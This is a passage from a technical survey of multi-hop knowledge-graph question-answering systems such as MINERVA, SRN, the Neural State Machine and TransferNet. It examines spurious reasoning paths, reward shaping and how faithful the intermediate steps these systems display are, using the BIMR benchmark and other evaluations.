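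In training, a walk earns a reward of 1 if it ends at the correct answer and 0 otherwise. The agent samples 20 walks for each training query, and the REINFORCE algorithm raises the probability of the choices made in walks that did better than usual. Das and colleagues also give the agent a small incentive to vary its choices.

MINERVA answers a new query using beam search, which keeps the 50 most probable partial paths after each step and extends them all. A path's probability is the product of the probabilities of its choices, so three choices with probabilities 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9 give a path probability of 0.27. MINERVA ranks entities by the probability of the path that reached them. It cannot return an entity that no surviving path reaches, even if the graph contains a good path to it.

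Each step of a MINERVA path is in the graph, each step starts where the previous one ended, and the path ends at the answer. Earlier steps also affect later ones, since they determine which edges are available. Removing the agent's memory of its earlier choices lowered Hits@1 by 27 percentage points on a small graph of kinship relations.

Some of the paths are odd to read. One example from Das and colleagues includes a wrong turn and the reverse edge that undid it, so the path contains steps from the search as well as the argument. One-to-many relations are a bigger problem, because each edge leads to only one entity and the agent has to divide its probability among those entities. Liu and colleagues' hop from the Best Actor Oscar leads to 97 winners, too many for a beam of 50.

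MINERVA's accuracy was respectable for a system that shows a path. Its main rivals, embedding models, score every entity in the graph and show no path. On NELL-995, a graph of facts extracted from the web, MINERVA's Hits@1 was 66.3%, compared with 67.2% for ConvE, a strong embedding model. On FB15K-237, a subset of Freebase, MINERVA scored 21.7% and ConvE 31.3%. Das and colleagues attribute this gap partly to one-to-many relations, which account for 54% of the queries in its validation set, and partly to a shortage of paths that recur often enough to learn from.

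### How a reward at the end teaches detours

The reward depends only on where a walk ends. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Graph Reasoning with Reward Shaping* (Lin, Socher and Xiong, 2018) gives the example of a query about Barack Obama's birthplace. An agent can go from Obama through endorsedBy to John McCain, through liveIn to the U.S., and backwards along locatedIn to Hawaii. Every edge is in the paper's example graph and Hawaii is the right answer, so the walk earns the full reward, although an endorsement is not evidence of where someone was born.

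Training can make a detour like this win over a better path. Suppose that an untrained agent takes a good path with probability 0.05, a detour to the same answer with probability 0.20, and paths that fail with probability 0.75. To keep the algebra simple, treat each whole path as one option with its own adjustable score $\theta_i$, and let softmax turn the scores into probabilities $p_i$. If $R_i$ is the reward for path $i$ and $J$ is the average reward, here 0.25, then

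$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_i} = p_i\,(R_i - J)$$

This comes to 0.05 × 0.75 = 0.0375 for the good path and 0.20 × 0.75 = 0.15 for the detour. Training therefore raises the detour's score four times as fast, only because the agent already takes it more often, and the gap widens. Once the agent nearly always reaches the answer, $J$ is close to 1 and training barely changes which paths it takes. Lin and colleagues add that spurious paths usually outnumber correct ones, so an agent often finds them first.

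Because MINERVA uses the same network for all queries, training discourages detours that often fail. Following endorsements to find a birthplace, for example, would give the wrong answer for most people. But a detour that works for many queries, for some statistical reason, can survive training.

Lin's group made two changes to MINERVA's training. The first concerns correct answers that are missing from the training graph, for which MINERVA gets no reward. Their agent gets partial credit instead, from an embedding model $f$ that estimates how likely the unlisted triple is to be true:

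$$R = R_b + (1 - R_b)\, f(e_s, r_q, e_T)$$

Here $R_b$ is the old reward of 0 or 1, $e_s$ is the starting entity and $e_T$ is the last one. The formula does not depend on the entities and relations in between, so the walk through McCain still earns 1. The second change, action dropout, does address spurious paths. It blocks a random selection of edges at each training step, which forces the agent to try other routes, but it does not make a good path more rewarding than a bad one with the same ending. Together, the changes raised Hits@1 on FB15K-237 from MINERVA's 21.7% to about 33%.

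Other designs reward or supervise more than where the path ends. *DeepPath* (2017), an earlier walking agent, also rewards short and varied paths. In *Improving Multi-hop Knowledge Base Question Answering by Learning Intermediate Supervision Signals*, He, Lan and colleagues (2021) train a second network to supply targets for the entities in the middle of the path. Two recent systems are built on language models. *Reward on Path* learns to prefer some answer-reaching paths over others, and *Repair Before Reinforce* (2026) rewards written reasoning that mentions the entities on the reference path, but only if the answer is correct.

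### The Stepwise Reasoning Network: walking in response to a question

Das and colleagues also tried MINERVA on film questions in English, representing each question as the average of its word embeddings. It answered 96.7% correctly, compared with 93.9% for a key-value memory network. But these questions needed only one step, so the test did not show whether the agent could answer questions that require following several relations.

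*Stepwise Reasoning for Multi-Relation Question Answering over Knowledge Graph with Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) addresses multi-hop questions with the Stepwise Reasoning Network (SRN). Feng's master's thesis, *Natural Language Question Answering via Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (2021), builds on SRN and describes its design. SRN reads the question with a recurrent network and then walks from the topic entity. At each step, it compares the relations on the available edges with the question's words and forms a new representation of the question. For "How old is Obama's daughter?", the word "daughter" should carry the most weight when SRN evaluates the relation Children, and "how old" when it evaluates Age. Another network tracks the choices made so far.

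SRN trains on questions and answers alone. Its Hits@1 scores on MetaQA, as Feng reports them, are far above those of the memory network that Zhang and colleagues tested:

| System | 1 hop | 2 hops | 3 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key-value memory network | 95.8% | 25.1% | 10.1% |
| SRN | 97.0% | 95.1% | 75.2% |
| Feng's agent | 95.6% | 48.5% | 16.7% |

On PathQuestion, SRN scored 96.3% on two-hop questions and 89.2% on three-hop questions, slightly higher than IRN, which learned from complete reference paths. This is impressive for a system trained without path labels, but all these scores depend only on where the walk ended, not on which relations it followed. In *Boosting question answering over knowledge graph with reward integration and policy evaluation*, Bi, Nie and colleagues warn that training without path labels can lead a system to follow the wrong relations.

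SRN's training has rewards for intermediate steps as well as for the answer, a technique known as reward shaping. Feng's agent, which uses a similar design, shows how such rewards can work. Each state $S_t$ gets a potential $\Phi(S_t)$, which measures how similar the relations chosen so far are to the question. A step then earns the increase in potential:

$$F_t = \gamma\,\Phi(S_{t+1}) - \Phi(S_t)$$

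The discount factor $\gamma$, at most 1, makes later rewards count for less. When we discount these step rewards and add them up over a walk of $T$ steps, the potentials in the middle cancel, leaving

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1} F_t = \gamma^{T}\,\Phi(S_{T+1}) - \Phi(S_1)$$

If every walk ends with a potential of zero, this sum is the same for all of them, so a spurious path, such as a detour, gets the same reward as a good path to the same answer. Potentials are usually chosen for this reason, since they leave the best policy unchanged, and the step rewards may still help the agent learn faster. Feng's agent keeps the final potential, so a path that resembles the question gets a slightly higher reward. But the agent learns the similarity measure during the same training, mostly from answers, so a high similarity does not guarantee that the relations match the question. Removing the shaping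 lowered accuracy by at most about one percentage point.

Feng also compared the agent's relations with PathQuestion's reference paths. When the first relation was wrong, the second was wrong about 97% of the time, as expected, because a wrong step changes which edges the agent can follow next. In three-hop questions, however, a wrong second relation hardly lowered the chance of a correct third one. Feng suspects that the dataset's circular questions are part of the reason. One such question asks for the dad of the daughter of Prince Christian Victor's dad. The answer is Christian Victor's dad, so an agent can earn the full reward by following Parents once and then staying there, without any step for "daughter".

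### Sixteen million paths and 96,019 rules

Lv, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Is Multi-Hop Reasoning Really Explainable?*, had people judge walking agents' paths on a large scale. Their benchmark, BIMR, uses MINERVA's original task of predicting missing triples. It has no questions in English, which changes what makes a path good. The question "How old is Obama's daughter?" specifies its own path, Children and then Age, but the query (Sheryl Crow, instrument, ?) does not. The path Sheryl Crow –occupation→ guitarist –uses→ guitar is evidence, strong or weak, for the missing triple. BIMR's results therefore do not measure how often SRN follows the wrong relations on MetaQA.

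One of their example queries is for the manner of death of the actor Chuck Connors. The agent that Lin's group built, called MultiHop in BIMR, finds the right answer, natural causes, by a path through Los Angeles. The city where someone was born or died does not explain how they died. The path succeeds because many people were born and died in Los Angeles and natural causes are the most common manner of death. When Lv and colleagues labelled MultiHop's paths by hand, they found more than 60% unreasonable, even though its training included action dropout to counter spurious paths.

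BIMR has three measures. Let $\mathcal{T}$ be the set of test triples. For a test triple $(h, r, t)$, let $c$ be 1 if the model finds at least one path from $h$ to the correct answer $t$, and 0 otherwise. Let $S(p)$ be the score, from 0 to 1, that people would give the model's best path to $t$. Path recall is the share of test triples with a path:

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\sum c}{|\mathcal{T}|}$$

Local interpretability is the average score of the paths that the model does find:

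$$\mathrm{LI} = \frac{\sum c\,S(p)}{\sum c}$$

Global interpretability multiplies the two:

$$\mathrm{GI} = \mathrm{PR} \times \mathrm{LI} = \frac{\sum c\,S(p)}{|\mathcal{T}|}$$

It is the average score over all test triples, with 0 wherever the model has no path. An unreasonable path therefore lowers the average no more than a missing path does, though a user might well prefer no explanation to a misleading one.

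To get the scores, Lv and colleagues built WD15K, a graph of 15,817 entities and 176,524 triples from Wikidata, and kept 5% of the triples for testing. They collected every path of up to three edges that connects the two ends of a test triple, about 16 million in all. As nobody could label that many, they removed the entities and kept only the relations. Sheryl Crow's path becomes the rule

$$\text{instrument}(X,Y) \leftarrow \text{occupation}(X,A) \wedge \text{uses}(A,Y)$$

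which also covers Tom Waits, the occupation pianist and the piano. This left 96,019 rules, and every path inherits the score of its rule.

People labelled only some of the possible rules, not all of them as stated in the abstract. Lv and colleagues first ran AnyBURL, a program that searches a graph for rules and gives each one a confidence, roughly the share of its predictions that turn out true. They then had people label the 15,458 rules with a confidence of at least 0.01, which are 16% of the rules but cover about nine tenths of the paths. For each rule, annotators rated up to ten sampled paths, 102,694 in total, as "reasonable" (1 point), "partially reasonable" (0.5) or "unreasonable" (0). The rule's score is the average of these ratings. The rule "the producer's spouse is in the cast" scored 0, although it correctly predicts that Rani Mukherjee appears in *Veer-Zaara*.

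The remaining rules received one of two fixed scores, based on samples of 500. Rules that AnyBURL had found with lower confidence got 0.005, and rules it had not found got 0.069.

### What the scores say about the agents

The table gives scores, multiplied by 100, for some of the systems. It lists the versions of MultiHop and RuleGuider that use the embedding model DistMult. The last column comes from a separate check in which people labelled a sample of each model's paths.

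| System | Hits@1 | Path recall | Local | Global | Global, own paths labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MINERVA | 37.5 | 70.7 | 28.1 | 19.8 | 25.3 |
| MultiHop | 41.8 | 89.4 | 30.6 | 27.4 | 29.1 |
| RuleGuider | 38.8 | 89.3 | 34.3 | 30.6 | 30.1 |
| AnyBURL | 45.9 | 98.9 | 38.4 | 38.0 | 35.9 |
| NeuralLP | 19.0 | 10.2 | 80.4 | 8.2 | 9.3 |
| Best available paths | – | 99.9 | 63.4 | 63.4 | – |

The last row shows that always choosing the highest-scoring path in the graph would score 63.4. The best walking agent, RuleGuider, reaches about half of that. The maximum of 63.4 also shows that the graph often contains no good path. The relation "cause of death" is especially hard to support, and one of the rules for it infers that a person died of the same cause as their spouse. An agent that answers such a query by walking has to show a weak path, however well it chooses.

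NeuralLP, a neural network that learns rules, has a local score of 80.4, more than twice that of any other model in the table. But it finds a path for only about one test triple in ten, because it relies on high-confidence rules and for most triples no such rule matches a real path. Its local score is an average over only the triples for which it finds a path, and these are probably the easy ones. The other models' averages include many harder triples, so the local scores are weak evidence of which model explains the same fact better. NeuralLP also ranks the correct answer first for 19.0% of triples, so for at least 8.8% it gives a correct answer without a path. Still, someone who wants an explanation only when a good one exists might reasonably prefer NeuralLP to MINERVA.

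AnyBURL did better than the walking agents on both accuracy and global interpretability. It answers a query with the most confident rule that applies, and confidence is a fair but imperfect guide to what people find reasonable, as the cast-member rule shows. RuleGuider adds the confidence of AnyBURL's rules to MultiHop's reward, to give a walking agent the same advantage. The global score rises from 27.4 to 30.6, but Hits@1 drops by three percentage points. In the check on the models' own paths, the gain is only one point, too small to distinguish from chance. Another version of MultiHop, built on ConvE, gained five points in that check and became much more accurate, so the method may help some agents more than others.

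The measures are hard to apply to what a user sees because BIMR scores the model's best path to the *correct* answer, even if the model ranks another answer first. With the wide beam of 512 that Lv and colleagues used, MINERVA finds a path to the correct answer for 70.7% of triples but ranks that answer first for only 37.5%. So nearly half of its scored paths lead to answers that it would not have given. The paths behind its top answers may be better or worse than the average scored path.

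### How far to trust the scores

Scoring paths by rule assumes that a path's quality depends on its relations and very little on its entities. This is often true, but the annotators gave half a point to Carly Simon's path through guitarist to guitar and a full point to Sheryl Crow's, although both follow the same rule. The choice of rules to label could also favour AnyBURL, because a reasonable rule that AnyBURL missed gets only 0.069.

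Lv and colleagues tested these shortcuts by having people label 300 paths from each model directly, with three annotators per path. They kept a path only if at least two annotators agreed. The resulting global scores differ from BIMR's by only 1.8 points on average, which is good support for the shortcuts in general.

Two models' scores change by much more than the average. The score of AMIE+, another rule miner, falls from 32.4 to 26.5, and MINERVA's rises from 19.8 to 25.3. With a sample of 300 paths, chance is unlikely to explain either change. MINERVA overtakes two versions of MultiHop and an agent called DIVINE. AnyBURL's score falls slightly, to 35.9, and its lead over MINERVA shrinks from 18.2 points to 10.6.

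Dividing these new scores by path recall gives the average quality of the paths each model found, which is practically the same for MINERVA (35.8) and AnyBURL (36.3). AnyBURL's remaining lead therefore comes from finding paths for more triples, not from finding more reasonable paths. This comparison is rough because the two models cover different triples. AnyBURL is still the better choice for someone who wants an acceptable explanation as often as possible, but the evidence that walking produces worse reasons than rule mining is weaker than the headline scores suggest.

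Lv and colleagues also built versions of the benchmark that need far fewer human labels. A rule's score in these versions depends on the confidence that a rule miner gave it, and a rule that the miner did not find scores 0. MINERVA's global score is between 0.4 and 5.4, depending on the miner, compared with 25.3 with human labels. On average over the models, their scores are off by 12 to 18 points. They are also less accurate for walking agents than for rule-based systems, so they would be a poor basis for comparing the two.

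### Reasonable paths and the paths a model relies on

BIMR measures whether people find a path reasonable, which Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility. A path with a low score may still represent the model accurately. MultiHop may have used the link between Los Angeles and natural causes, and a person who sees this bad reasoning can decide not to add the predicted triple to the graph. A more convincing path would have scored higher, even if the agent had not used it.

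Walking agents guarantee part of what a faithful path requires, since they can't return an entity without a path to it. But they may not have chosen the path because of its relations. In MINERVA, each option includes the embedding of the entity at the far end of the edge. An agent could therefore learn that "natural causes" is the usual answer to queries about manner of death, and take whichever edge leads there. It would print the same path as an agent that had learned something about Los Angeles. One could check for this by retraining the agent without entity embeddings and comparing the paths. According to Lin and colleagues, Das's group set these embeddings to zero on two small graphs, but BIMR has no such comparison.

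Deleting an edge from the printed path is also not a conclusive test of whether that path mattered. Several paths in the beam may end at the same entity, and Lin's agent gives each entity the score of its best path. If that path is removed, the entity gets the score of its next best path, and the answer may stay the same. An unchanged answer would show that the agent had more than one way to reach it, but not that the printed path was irrelevant.

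Newer studies have addressed parts of this problem, mostly on a smaller scale or by judging something other than paths. For *AdaPath* (2026), nine biomedical experts rated the reasoning of three systems on ten questions, without knowing which system had produced it. They scored separately whether the steps were biologically valid and whether they helped to answer the question. This improves on BIMR's single scale, because a path can consist of true facts and still be irrelevant to the question, but ten questions are too few to estimate how often that happens. In *Rule2Text* (2025), three expert annotators and a language model judged plain-English explanations of graph rules. A language model that reliably agreed with people could greatly reduce the human work in an audit like BIMR's, but the *Rule2Text* judgements are about how well a text explains a rule, not whether a path supports a prediction.

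In *RAW-Explainer*, Kubo, Lamichhane and Difallah (2025) replace human judges with an automatic evaluator. They study graph neural networks that combine many paths, and explain each prediction by extracting a small connected part of the graph. This part can be thousands of times smaller than the graph the network was trained on, so the network may behave differently on it even if nothing relevant is missing. They therefore built an evaluator that can handle such small graphs.

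## The Neural State Machine: right answers with wrong intermediate entities

A walking agent follows one edge at a time, which is awkward when a relation leads to many entities. The Neural State Machine (NSM) of He et al. avoids this problem by giving every entity in part of the graph a probability at each step, so it can follow all the actors in a film at once. People can read its most probable entities as steps towards the answer. NSM answered 98.9% of MetaQA's three-hop questions correctly, but when He et al. compared its intermediate entities with the right ones, they found that it often gave the wrong entities high probabilities.

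### How NSM spreads probability over the graph

Hudson and Manning designed the original NSM in 2019 for questions about images, and He et al. adapted it to knowledge graphs. For each question, He et al. first extract a subgraph of entities near the topic entity, with about 500 entities on average for MetaQA and about 1,400 for WebQSP. NSM then takes four steps for CWQ questions and three for all others, even if the question needs only one hop.

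Each step has an instruction, a vector made from the question's words. A recurrent network turns the words into vectors $h_1, \dots, h_l$, and the last of these, $q$, represents the whole question. At step $k$, NSM computes

$$q^{(k)} = W^{(k)}[i^{(k-1)}; q] + b^{(k)}, \qquad \alpha_j^{(k)} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\big(W_\alpha(q^{(k)} \odot h_j) + b_\alpha\big), \qquad i^{(k)} = \sum_j \alpha_j^{(k)} h_j$$

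where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and the $W$ and $b$ terms are learned. The weights $\alpha_j^{(k)}$ determine how much each word contributes to the instruction. For "How old is Obama's daughter?", "daughter" should dominate one instruction and "how old" a later one. The instructions depend only on the question, so NSM cannot change them in response to what it finds in the graph.

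An entity's vector starts as a learned function of the relations around it and contains nothing about the entity's own identity. Malia and Sasha therefore start with identical vectors, since each has one Children edge and one Age edge. At each step, an entity $e$ receives a message along every triple that connects it to a neighbour $e'$:

$$\tilde e^{(k)} = \sum_{(e', r, e)} p_{e'}^{(k-1)}\, \sigma\big(i^{(k)} \odot W_R\, r\big)$$

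The factor $\sigma(\cdot)$ measures how well the relation $r$ matches the instruction, and $p_{e'}^{(k-1)}$ is the neighbour's probability after the previous step. NSM then combines the messages with the entity's old vector, using a small neural network (FFN), and calculates a new probability for every entity:

$$e^{(k)} = \mathrm{FFN}\big([e^{(k-1)}; \tilde e^{(k)}]\big), \qquad p_e^{(k)} = \frac{\exp(w^\top e^{(k)})}{\sum_u \exp(w^\top u^{(k)})}$$

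The sum in the last denominator covers every entity $u$ in the subgraph. In *ReaRev* (2022), Mavromatis and Karypis use nearly the same update and state explicitly that all the probability starts on the topic entities.

In the Obama example, Barack starts with probability 1. If the first instruction matches Children, both daughters receive the same message and the same probability, ideally 0.5 each. This handles a one-to-many relation better than IRN's single point between the two daughters. But NSM outputs only entities, not relations. If someone both directed a film and acted in it, a high probability for that person does not show which relation mattered.

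### Why the highlighted entities need not form a walk

NSM comes closer to following edges than IRN does. Its messages travel only along triples in the subgraph, and their strength depends on the previous step's probabilities. Unlike IRN's printed entities, NSM's intermediate entities therefore affect the answer.

However, two features of the equations allow NSM to highlight an entity that has no edge to any it highlighted in the previous step, whereas MINERVA can only move along an edge from its current position. The vector $e^{(k-1)}$ feeds into $e^{(k)}$, so an entity keeps part of its earlier representation even when it receives no message. The final formula also distributes probability over every entity in the subgraph, not just neighbours of the entities highlighted in the previous step.

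A jump can occur even when message passing works as intended. Suppose that NSM's first distribution gives Michelle Obama 0.4 and each daughter 0.3, and that the graph does not contain Michelle's age. At the next step, the daughters' messages along Age raise the probabilities of 18 and 14. Reading off the most probable entity at each step might then give Barack Obama, Michelle Obama, 18. No edge connects Michelle Obama to 18, and the answer came through Malia, who isn't in the sequence.

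### Two film questions

One of He's examples asks for the genres of films starring actors from *The Nine Lives of Fritz the Cat*. The right path goes from the film to its actors, then to their films and those films' genres. But paths through directors also reach the correct answer, so training on answers alone can reward these paths too, as it does with walking agents.

In the other example, the wrong person leads to a wrong answer. The question is "what types are the movies written by the screenwriter of the music lovers". The screenwriter is Melvyn Bragg, who also wrote the war film *Play Dirty*. He wrote *Isadora* too, but the graph has no genre for it, so the expected answer is War. At the first step, NSM gives Bragg a probability of 0.51 and Ken Russell, the director of *The Music Lovers*, 0.48. Its final answer is Drama instead of War.

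Showing only the top entity would give Bragg, the right person, followed by the wrong answer. IRN has a similar problem because it prints one relation but computes with a blend of relations. In the Bragg example, the full distribution is much more useful than its top entry because it shows that almost half the probability went to the director.

### A teacher that also reasons backwards

To supply targets for the intermediate entities, He's group trained a second network, the teacher. Both ends of the path are known during training, so the teacher can reason forwards from the topic entity and backwards from the answer. If a question takes $n$ steps, the forward distribution after step $k$ should match the backward distribution after step $n-k$, because both describe the same point on the path.

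He's group tried two designs. The parallel teacher has a separate NSM for each direction. The hybrid teacher makes one round trip, so its backward pass starts from the forward pass's final state and uses the same instructions in reverse order. In both designs, the teacher's loss is

$$L_t = D_{KL}(p_f^{(n)}, p_f^*) + \lambda_b\, D_{KL}(p_b^{(n)}, p_b^*) + \lambda_c \sum_{k=1}^{n-1} D_{JS}(p_f^{(k)}, p_b^{(n-k)})$$

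The subscripts $f$ and $b$ mean forward and backward. The target $p_f^*$ divides the probability equally among the correct answers, and $p_b^*$ does the same for the topic entities. $D_{KL}$ and $D_{JS}$ are standard measures of how much two distributions differ, and both are zero when the distributions are identical. The first two terms train the forward direction to end at the correct answers and the backward direction to end at the topic entities. The last term trains the two directions to agree on the intermediate steps. Good settings were $\lambda_b = 0.1$ and $\lambda_c = 0.01$, which give agreement a small weight.

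Once the teacher has finished training, its two distributions are averaged to make a target for the ordinary NSM, the student:

$$p_t^{(k)} = \tfrac12\big(p_f^{(k)} + p_b^{(n-k)}\big), \qquad L_s = D_{KL}(p_s^{(n)}, p_f^*) + \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{n-1} D_{KL}(p_s^{(k)}, p_t^{(k)})$$

Suppose, for a two-step version of the Obama question, that the forward pass gives Michelle 0.4 and each daughter 0.3, while the backward pass from the ages gives each daughter 0.5. The student's target is then 0.2 for Michelle and 0.4 for each daughter. The teacher needs no labels beyond the answers, and only the student runs on new questions. However, *QAGCN* (2022) points out that each question requires three rounds of reasoning during training, two by the teacher and one by the student.

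In the Fritz example, going forwards through the director Robert Taylor is likely to lead to *Devil's Doorway* and *Coffin Rock*, but the backward pass cannot reach these films from the answer, and this disagreement counts against Taylor. Agreement between the two passes can thus remove entities that lead away from the answer, but not a spurious path, which connects the topic entity to the answer and can therefore be followed in both directions. The detour from Barack through Michelle and a daughter to an age is one such path, and only the match between instructions and relations can rule it out.

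### Better answers on real questions, no change on MetaQA

The table gives Hits@1 for the student on its own and with each kind of teacher.

| Student | WebQSP | CWQ | MetaQA, 3 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 68.7% | 47.6% | 98.9% |
| Parallel teacher | 73.9% | 48.3% | 98.9% |
| Hybrid teacher | 74.3% | 48.8% | 98.9% |

The gain on WebQSP is large, about 92 of the 1,639 test questions, but not all of it comes from making the two directions agree. Without the agreement term, the hybrid teacher still raised the score to 73.0%, and a teacher that reasoned only forwards raised it to 70.7%. A forward-only teacher reasons in the same direction as the student, so some of the improvement probably comes from training on another network's probabilities, which is known to help in other tasks. On CWQ, the one-directional teachers slightly lowered the score.

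On MetaQA's three-hop questions, the untaught student was already within 0.1 points of the maximum score, because the extracted subgraph contains a correct answer for only 99.0% of them. To make the task harder, He's group trained on a single example of each question template, fewer than 300 examples per dataset. With so few examples, the teacher helped on MetaQA too. The untaught student scored 90.6% on three-hop questions, compared with 97.0% with the parallel teacher and 95.6% with the hybrid one.

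### Precision and recall of the intermediate entities

MetaQA's templates give the reference paths, so He et al. could work out the right intermediate entities. For three-hop questions, excluding the final hop, they measured precision (the share of the entities a network finds that are right) and recall (the share of the right entities that the network finds).

| Network | Hop 1 precision | Hop 1 recall | Hop 2 precision | Hop 2 recall |
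|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student, no teacher | 61.0% | 60.6% | 99.9% | 70.2% |
| Parallel teacher | 80.0% | 59.0% | 95.0% | 68.9% |
| Hybrid teacher | 99.9% | 56.0% | 99.7% | 63.0% |

The student that answers 98.9% of these questions correctly has a first-hop precision of only 61.0%. Its second-hop entities are almost all right, which would be surprising if it had continued from the wrong people, so the low precision doesn't mean that 39% of the answers came through wrong entities. A wrong person may have little effect on the next step. If NSM highlights a director but the next instruction is to find films that someone acted in, the director passes a strong message only to films they also acted in. Or the right people may have had probabilities too low to count as found but high enough to influence the next step. (He et al. do not state their cut-off.) In either case, the highlighted entities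 would be a poor guide to the ones that influenced the answer.

The hybrid teacher almost never highlights a wrong entity at the first hop, but it misses 44% of the right ones, slightly more than the student does, and its second-hop recall is also lower. This is still an improvement for someone reading the output, because a list of some of a film's actors is less misleading than a list that mixes actors with directors. But the incomplete list would be a poor basis for checking whether the system had considered every actor.

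### What remains unmeasured

The table of intermediate entities has no row for the student after teaching, so the evidence that teaching improved the student's own steps comes mainly from the question about *The Music Lovers*. The teacher gave Bragg 0.99 at the first step, and the taught student then answered War with a probability of 0.99. Lan and colleagues, whose survey shares authors with the NSM paper, write that the experiments showed an effective reduction in spurious reasoning. That is plausible, but the published figures show better intermediate entities only for the teacher. For the student, they show better answers.

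There is also no such measurement for WebQSP, where teaching improved the answers most. Its annotated queries would have allowed a similar check on many questions.

A more direct test would replace NSM's first distribution with the right entities and see how the answers change, as Zhou and colleagues did with IRN's relations. This is possible in NSM because later messages depend on that distribution. Teaching can't replace this test because it changes all the student's weights, and any of those changes could improve the answers.

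### An outside check on NSM's chains

In *GNN2R*, Wang, Rossetto and colleagues (2023) tested NSM on PathQuestion. They treated high-probability entities as NSM's reasoning chain and compared the chain's triples with the reference path. On two-hop questions, 94.2% of the answers were correct, but the triples had a precision of 14% and a recall of 28%. On three-hop questions, 97.1% of the answers were correct, but precision was 13% and recall was 23%.

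These scores are much lower than those on MetaQA, but the two tests measure different things. Wang's group had to convert NSM's probabilities into triples, and a chain can have the right entities but the wrong relation between them. They also don't say whether they trained NSM with a teacher. Their own system reached 97% precision and recall on the two-hop questions, so high scores are possible with this scoring method. The result is good evidence that a correct path can't be reliably recovered from NSM's probabilities, but weaker evidence that NSM reasoned along the wrong paths.

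In one of their examples, the WebQSP question "who is gimli's father in the hobbit", the NSM model that He's group released gives the right answer, Gloin, with a chain from Gimli to his species, Dwarf, and then to Gloin. The chain is wrong as an explanation, but the species probably didn't single out Gloin, because every other dwarf in the graph shares it. The graph also has a direct parent edge between Gimli and Gloin, so the question needs only one hop, but NSM takes three steps. "Dwarf" may just be where the model put probability during an unneeded step.

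### What later systems did with the teacher

*Knowledge-enhanced Iterative Instruction Generation and Reasoning for Knowledge Base Question Answering* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2022) kept the teacher but based each new instruction on the current state of the graph as well as the question. The system scored 75.3% on WebQSP and 50.2% on CWQ. Without the teacher, it scored 70.4% and 48.2%, which supports He's finding that teaching improves answers.

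Du's group also manually examined the multi-hop WebQSP questions that their system answered correctly and NSM did not. In 58% of these cases, their system first highlighted a wrong intermediate entity and corrected itself later. For a question about who plays London Tipton in *Suite Life on Deck*, it first moved to a different series, *Suite Life of Zack and Cody*, and still found the actor, Brenda Song. Such recovery helps accuracy, but it means a correct answer can follow a wrong step even in a system with a teacher.

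Mavromatis and Karypis trained a model without a teacher, on answers alone, and it scored 76.4% on WebQSP and 52.9% on CWQ, both higher than the NSM trained with a teacher. Their model considers all the instructions at every step instead of following a fixed order, and uses the graph to revise them. It also reads questions with a pretrained language model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the teacher. Still, developers who care only about answer accuracy have little reason to work on improving the intermediate entities.

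In *Subgraph Retrieval Enhanced Model for Multi-hop Knowledge Base Question Answering*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained a separate component to select a smaller subgraph as NSM's input, using the shortest paths between topic entities and answers as training targets. This raised NSM's score on CWQ from 46.3% to 50.2%. But a shortest path can also be spurious. When Wang and colleagues tested the combined system on two-hop PathQuestion, its chains matched the reference paths no better than NSM's own.

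*Reliable Reasoning Path* (2025) also applies reasoning in both directions to language models. Its system trains forward and backward entity distributions to reinforce each other, then uses them to generate paths that guide a language model's answer. *Reward on Path* instead learns rewards for relation paths, so its training signal covers the relations that NSM's output omits.

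## TransferNet: moving scores along edges by matrix multiplication

NSM sends its messages along real edges, but each entity also keeps part of its earlier vector, so a highlighted entity may have no edge to the one highlighted at the previous step. *TransferNet* (Shi, Cao and colleagues, 2021) prevents this by giving each entity a single numerical score, computed only from the previous step's scores and the graph's edges. When the relations are ordinary labels, a reader could calculate the scores by hand from the relation probabilities. But each score adds up many paths, and when the relations are sentences instead of labels, a component outside the path determines many of the answers.

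### Two hops on the Obama graph

TransferNet starts with a row vector $a^0$ that gives the topic entity a score of 1 and every other entity 0. At hop $t$, it weights the question's words, combines their vectors into a query vector $q^t$, and uses a linear layer and a softmax to turn $q^t$ into a probability $p^t_r$ for every relation $r$. It then builds a matrix $W^t$ with a row and a column for each entity. The entry for row $i$ and column $j$ is the total probability of the relations that lead from entity $e_i$ to entity $e_j$, or 0 if there is no edge. One multiplication then moves the scores:

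$$W^t_{ij} = \sum_{r:\,(e_i, r, e_j) \in G} p^t_r, \qquad a^t = a^{t-1} W^t$$

For "How old is Obama's daughter?", suppose that the first hop depends mostly on the word "daughter" and gives Children 0.9 and Age 0.1. (TransferNet also adds reverse relations, which this example leaves out.) With the entities in the order Barack, Malia, Sasha, 18, 14, the first matrix is

$$W^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.9 & 0.9 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0.1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 0.1 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

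Multiplying $a^0 = (1, 0, 0, 0, 0)$ by this matrix selects Barack's row, so $a^1 = (0, 0.9, 0.9, 0, 0)$. Each daughter gets the full 0.9, whereas a walking agent would have to divide its probability between them.

The second hop depends mostly on "how old" and gives Age a score of 0.9 and Children 0.1. Multiplying each daughter's score by the Age score gives 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for both Malia's age, 18, and Sasha's, 14, so $a^2 = (0, 0, 0, 0.81, 0.81)$. IRN, which finds entities by vector similarity, could answer 16, an age that nobody in the family has. TransferNet would give 16 a score of 0, because no edge leads to it from either daughter.

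TransferNet always runs for a fixed number of hops, three on MetaQA and two on WebQSP and CWQ. From the whole question, it also predicts a probability $c_t$ that the answer lies $t$ hops away, and the final scores are a mixture:

$$a^* = \sum_t c_t\, a^t$$

If it gives one hop a weight of 0.05 and two hops a weight of 0.95, each age scores about 0.77 and each daughter 0.045, so the answer is an age.

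Training compares $a^*$ with a vector that has a 1 for every correct answer and needs no labels for the relations or entities in between. A small change in any relation probability has a calculable effect on the final scores, so training can adjust every hop even when the right answer does not yet rank first. A walking agent, by contrast, gets no reward until it happens to reach an answer. On MetaQA, TransferNet was as accurate when trained on a tenth of the questions, about 33,000, as when trained on the full set.

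On MetaQA, Shi's group also trained the hop probabilities on the correct number of hops for each question. Leaving this out lowered average accuracy only from 99.4% to 98.6%.

### ReifKB, a simpler predecessor

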